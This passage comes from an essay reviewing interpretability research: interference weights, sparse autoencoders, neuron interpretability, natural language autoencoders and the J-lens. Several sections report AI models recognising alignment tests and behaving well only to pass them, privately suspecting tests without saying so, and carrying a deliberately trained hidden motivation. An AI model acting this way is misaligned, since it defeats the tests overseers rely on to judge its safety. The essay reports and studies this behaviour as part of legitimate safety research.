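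In this simple case, large weights are usually real. A more complicated toy network produced real and interference weights of similar sizes, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues thought interference might be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. They traced one prompt at a time mainly to avoid it, but this method leaves out connections between features that are never active together.

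Turner and colleagues then looked for interference in a tiny but real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights. The original model needs far fewer because it passes everything through 256 shared dimensions.

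They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight w that connects an input of strength s directly to a possible next token, the formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

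where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Take a weight of 2 and an input of strength 1. If p is 0.3, the result is 0.42. If p is 0.0001, it is about 0.0002, because doubling or tripling a negligible probability changes almost nothing. A large weight can therefore be nearly irrelevant.

One such weight appears when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The final "E" follows the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the correct "E" up to second place.

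Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, but these estimates ignore how weights interact when many are removed together.

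Turner and colleagues concluded that filtering out interference would not be enough. They suspected that better features, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, would make the model look simpler. Calculating helpfulness for every weight also takes too much compute, even in a model this small.

### From small parts to the whole

Zooming out was the last item on Olah's list, and progress on the others has made it more pressing. Even after pruning, a circuit-tracing graph for one next token often has hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections. Gurnee and colleagues called this a "complexity tax". They reduced it in the line-breaking study by describing ten features as one curve, but they knew which quantity to look for. Using the same approach elsewhere would take a lot of researchers' time and might not work for concepts less orderly than a count.

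The team has also tried to describe models without listing their parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. This helps auditors but doesn't explain how the model reached that belief. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require faithful descriptions.

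In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted its focus from breaking models into parts to nearer-term safety work and to studying models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. By then the team had substantially reduced the problem of superposition across layers and could explain some of what attention heads do. It could measure interference weights in a tiny model but had no practical way to separate them in a large one. Missing features and zooming out remained the hardest problems. In 2025 the team was training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worried that it would eventually need billions. A year later, even a one-layer transformer had too many useful connections for anyone to read.

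## How far the site set the field's agenda, and whether it was the right one

Dictionary learning is the best test of the site's influence. Many groups took it up after Anthropic published on it, but Anthropic was not the first to try it on language models.

### Who started dictionary learning and who spread it

*Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) suggested that researchers might undo superposition by searching for a larger set of directions behind a network's activations. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked outside Anthropic, posted early results from trying this with sparse autoencoders, mostly on artificial data. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, including Sharkey, reported using the method to find interpretable features in small open language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed about three weeks later.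 Outsiders therefore have a better claim to the method than Anthropic does, though they were working on a problem the site had made prominent.

Anthropic contributed detail and scale. Its 2023 paper examined a one-layer model with 512 neurons at great length. According to *Circuits Updates – January 2024*, the team had by then moved on to an eight-layer model and then to models with billions of parameters, where it found features that responded to the same concept in many languages. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which only people with access to the model could have done. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looks back on the excitement and the tens of millions of dollars that went into the field.

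Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recounted in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made autoencoders for the company's open Gemma models. Another group's Llama Scope does the same for Llama. Even Arora and colleagues, who doubt that the method is necessary, call it a dominant approach. They cite the Anthropic and Cunningham papers together.

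Outside groups also developed ideas that Anthropic later used. In a January 2024 note, Adly Templeton and three colleagues described training a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. They couldn't yet tell whether the features were better than the usual ones, but the method made circuits much easier to analyse. Two outside groups published full papers on these dictionaries, called transcoders, later that year, and Anthropic based its 2025 circuit tracing work on a version of them.

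*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, raises several problems with dictionary learning that the site had already named: the reconstructions leave too much out, the arrangement of features goes unexplained, and splitting up activations doesn't by itself reveal how a model computes. The review goes well beyond Olah's 2024 list in covering how to apply interpretability to practical goals and how the field should deal with social and political questions.

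The match is good evidence that the site's problems had become common ground, since most of the review's authors came from outside Anthropic and the review passed peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. But it is not independent confirmation that the site chose the right problems, because three of the authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation and another, Martin Wattenberg, had co-written *Toy Models of Superposition*.

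Anthropic also influences the field by bringing researchers together and supplying tools. Anthropic and Goodfire organised a meeting in August 2025 on the next five years of interpretability, for which Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2026 the public platform Neuronpedia added a series of the site's new tools, including the J-lens within four days of the paper's publication.

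### The case for explaining everything

In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah treated superposition as an obstacle to finding reliable features. With those features as a foundation, researchers could study the larger structures inside a network and answer safety questions they otherwise couldn't.

Elhage and colleagues had already described one such question in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which is whether a model will ever deliberately deceive its users. Testing can show only that it didn't do so in the tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects one. If researchers could list every feature and understand what each one does, they could check whether anything in the model supports deception, but an incomplete list might omit the relevant features.

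One commenter on the DeepMind essay made a more general argument for basic science, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. A field that funds only projects with foreseeable benefits within ten years may never find its most important ideas. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so people who see a way to reduce risk through such improvements should generally prefer it.

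In January 2024, Olah and four colleagues wrote in the Updates that the team had grown and had encouraging results from dictionary learning, so it could work on more directions. The same issue contains a reason for doubt. Adam Jermyn and four colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. They found features for different ways of drawing each digit. They had also hoped the reconstruction error would fall quickly as the dictionary grew and then level off, which would have suggested that the network had a definite number of features and that they had found them. The error didn't follow this pattern, and getting it low took either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once.

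The features might therefore have been just clusters of similar images. Jermyn and colleagues saw the same pattern in their language-model work and left open whether features were real parts of the network or only a useful abstraction. The safety argument depends on the answer, because nobody can check a complete list of features if the list has no natural end.

The other difficulty is time, since researchers may not come to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the possibility of doing so "tantalizing", which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will happen.

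### Judging the work by its uses

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was listed as second author on the site's first paper. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if other safety techniques filled the gaps.

That December, Nanda and colleagues announced that the whole team had made this change. Their co-authors included Josh Engels and Lewis Smith, who had written two of the earlier criticisms of sparse autoencoders and the theory behind them. Nanda and his colleagues didn't rule out complete reverse-engineering or want all work on it to stop, but they felt it was still far out of reach.

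Their main complaint was that researchers had been fooling themselves about progress. In 2024 the DeepMind team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A perfect score would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a small improvement in an imperfect score mattered. In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues thought they should have used proxy tasks, measurable tasks on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

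When the team did try such tasks, the results were mostly disappointing. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge also went poorly. These failures undercut the expectation that a more readable description of a model would automatically be more useful, though they don't show that the features are meaningless.

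Nanda and colleagues cited work at Anthropic as a success. In the company's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The team had made the test at least partly useful again without fully understanding the model.

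The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that this way of judging research will eventually crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take extra work and have to compete on the same measure with methods that never look inside the model. Whichever methods score best survive, even if they explain little. The Sonnet case is a partial answer, because subtracting the direction revealed something that Anthropic's original tests had missed. But researchers already knew to look for that concept, and the same approach is less obviously suited to finding a danger that nobody has thought of.

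*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls the two camps "pragmatic" and "ambitious" and argues that each is missing something. But both had accepted for years that individual neurons were a poor place to start.

### Whether the field left neurons too soon

Arora and colleagues tested that assumption on subject–verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", a model should continue with "does" rather than "do". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

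faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term measures the preference for the right verb, and the baseline is the preference that remains when every neuron is set to its average value. If the preference is 4 points in the full model, 0 in the baseline and 3.8 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their average values to see whether the preference disappeared.

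About 100 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to control its behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons for the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because researchers measured each layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap with feature circuits. The result is strong for this task, but the sentences follow simple templates, and grammar may be easier to isolate than a complicated decision.

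Cammarata makes a much broader claim, starting with the field's original evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example.

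He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

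Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion in language models comes from neurons that branch out from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last examples would probably call the neuron polysemantic. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that roughly 90% of cases had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job.

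The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests more of this. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

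Anthropic's own evidence points in a similar direction. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported on the company's alignment blog that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could respond to cats in one passage and cars in another without adding both concepts at once. The theory of superposition also predicts that features sharing a neuron will seldom be active together. But the finding is evidence against a denser kind of mixing, in which each neuron carries pieces of many unrelated features at the same time.

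A reply on LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Researchers look inside models because models sometimes do unexpected things, so an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters. The author wants tests on nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. They also suggest checking whether a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

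Part of the superposition problem would remain even if every neuron were perfectly clean. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write into the same 4,096 dimensions. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap, and interference weights can still appear. The neuron work casts doubt on whether researchers need a learned dictionary to name a model's parts, but it is much less help in reading the connections between them.

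### The site's own change of direction

Anthropic's team announced its new priorities in December 2026, but its papers showed the change by that spring. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May, drop the fixed dictionary. One copy of the model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description, so the output is a paragraph that anyone can read rather than a list of features that a specialist has to interpret. One of the lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni, had published evidence that sparse autoencoders often perform worse than simpler methods.

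Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The tool's descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The difference is reassuring, because a tool that produced false signs of suspicion should have produced them in real conversations too.

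Anthropic also trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The tool's descriptions also contain errors, such as phrases that don't appear in the text. Researchers can catch those by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on everything a model does would take too much computation.

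The J-lens paper of July is narrower by design. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The lens's table for each layer, J, covers effects on later words as well as the current one, and the lens uses it to score every word in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the activation, W is the model's table for turning its final activations into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Averaging J over many passages is important because it keeps directions that lead to the word "Spanish" in many different passages and mostly removes those that do so in only one.

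Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can express with a few words. In one experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Bonjour" when asked how to say hello. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so the change had affected its deliberate answers but not its routine prediction.

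In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Most of what the model does lies outside it. The character counts in the line-breaking study, for example, enter it only when a task calls for them. Apart from some extensions, the lens handles only single-token concepts, and its output in the first third of the layers is mostly noise. A team that still expected to explain everything soon would have had little reason to devote a major paper to such a partial tool.

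In the December update, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This had proved difficult, and the team now gave more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models' written reasoning was becoming less useful as a guide. OpenAI has reported a similar decline, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was the need to investigate incidents of misbehaviour, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

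Lindsey reported better progress in turning activations into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main line of defence. The team has also kept working on its older methods. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson were developing a version of the sparse autoencoder that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

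### What the disagreement turns on

The dispute between the ambitious and pragmatic camps depends partly on whether anyone can explain a whole model soon enough for the explanation to be useful. The neuron results are the best recent news for the ambitious camp. If neurons are mostly readable, researchers can skip the costly and imperfect step of training a dictionary, and AI agents can write the neuron descriptions. Neuronpedia put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online in November 2026. But describing individual neurons is only a start. Turner and colleagues were left with too many connections to read even in a one-layer model, and nobody has shown how to condense a model the size of Claude into an explanation a person could follow.

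The answer also depends on how far developers can rely on tools that capture only part of a model. A positive finding is more reliable because researchers can test it. If a description suggests that Claude suspects it is being tested, for example, they can change the prompt, alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. When a tool finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the tool missed a warning sign. Partial tools are therefore well suited to investigating incidents, but much less suited to certifying that a new model is safe to release.
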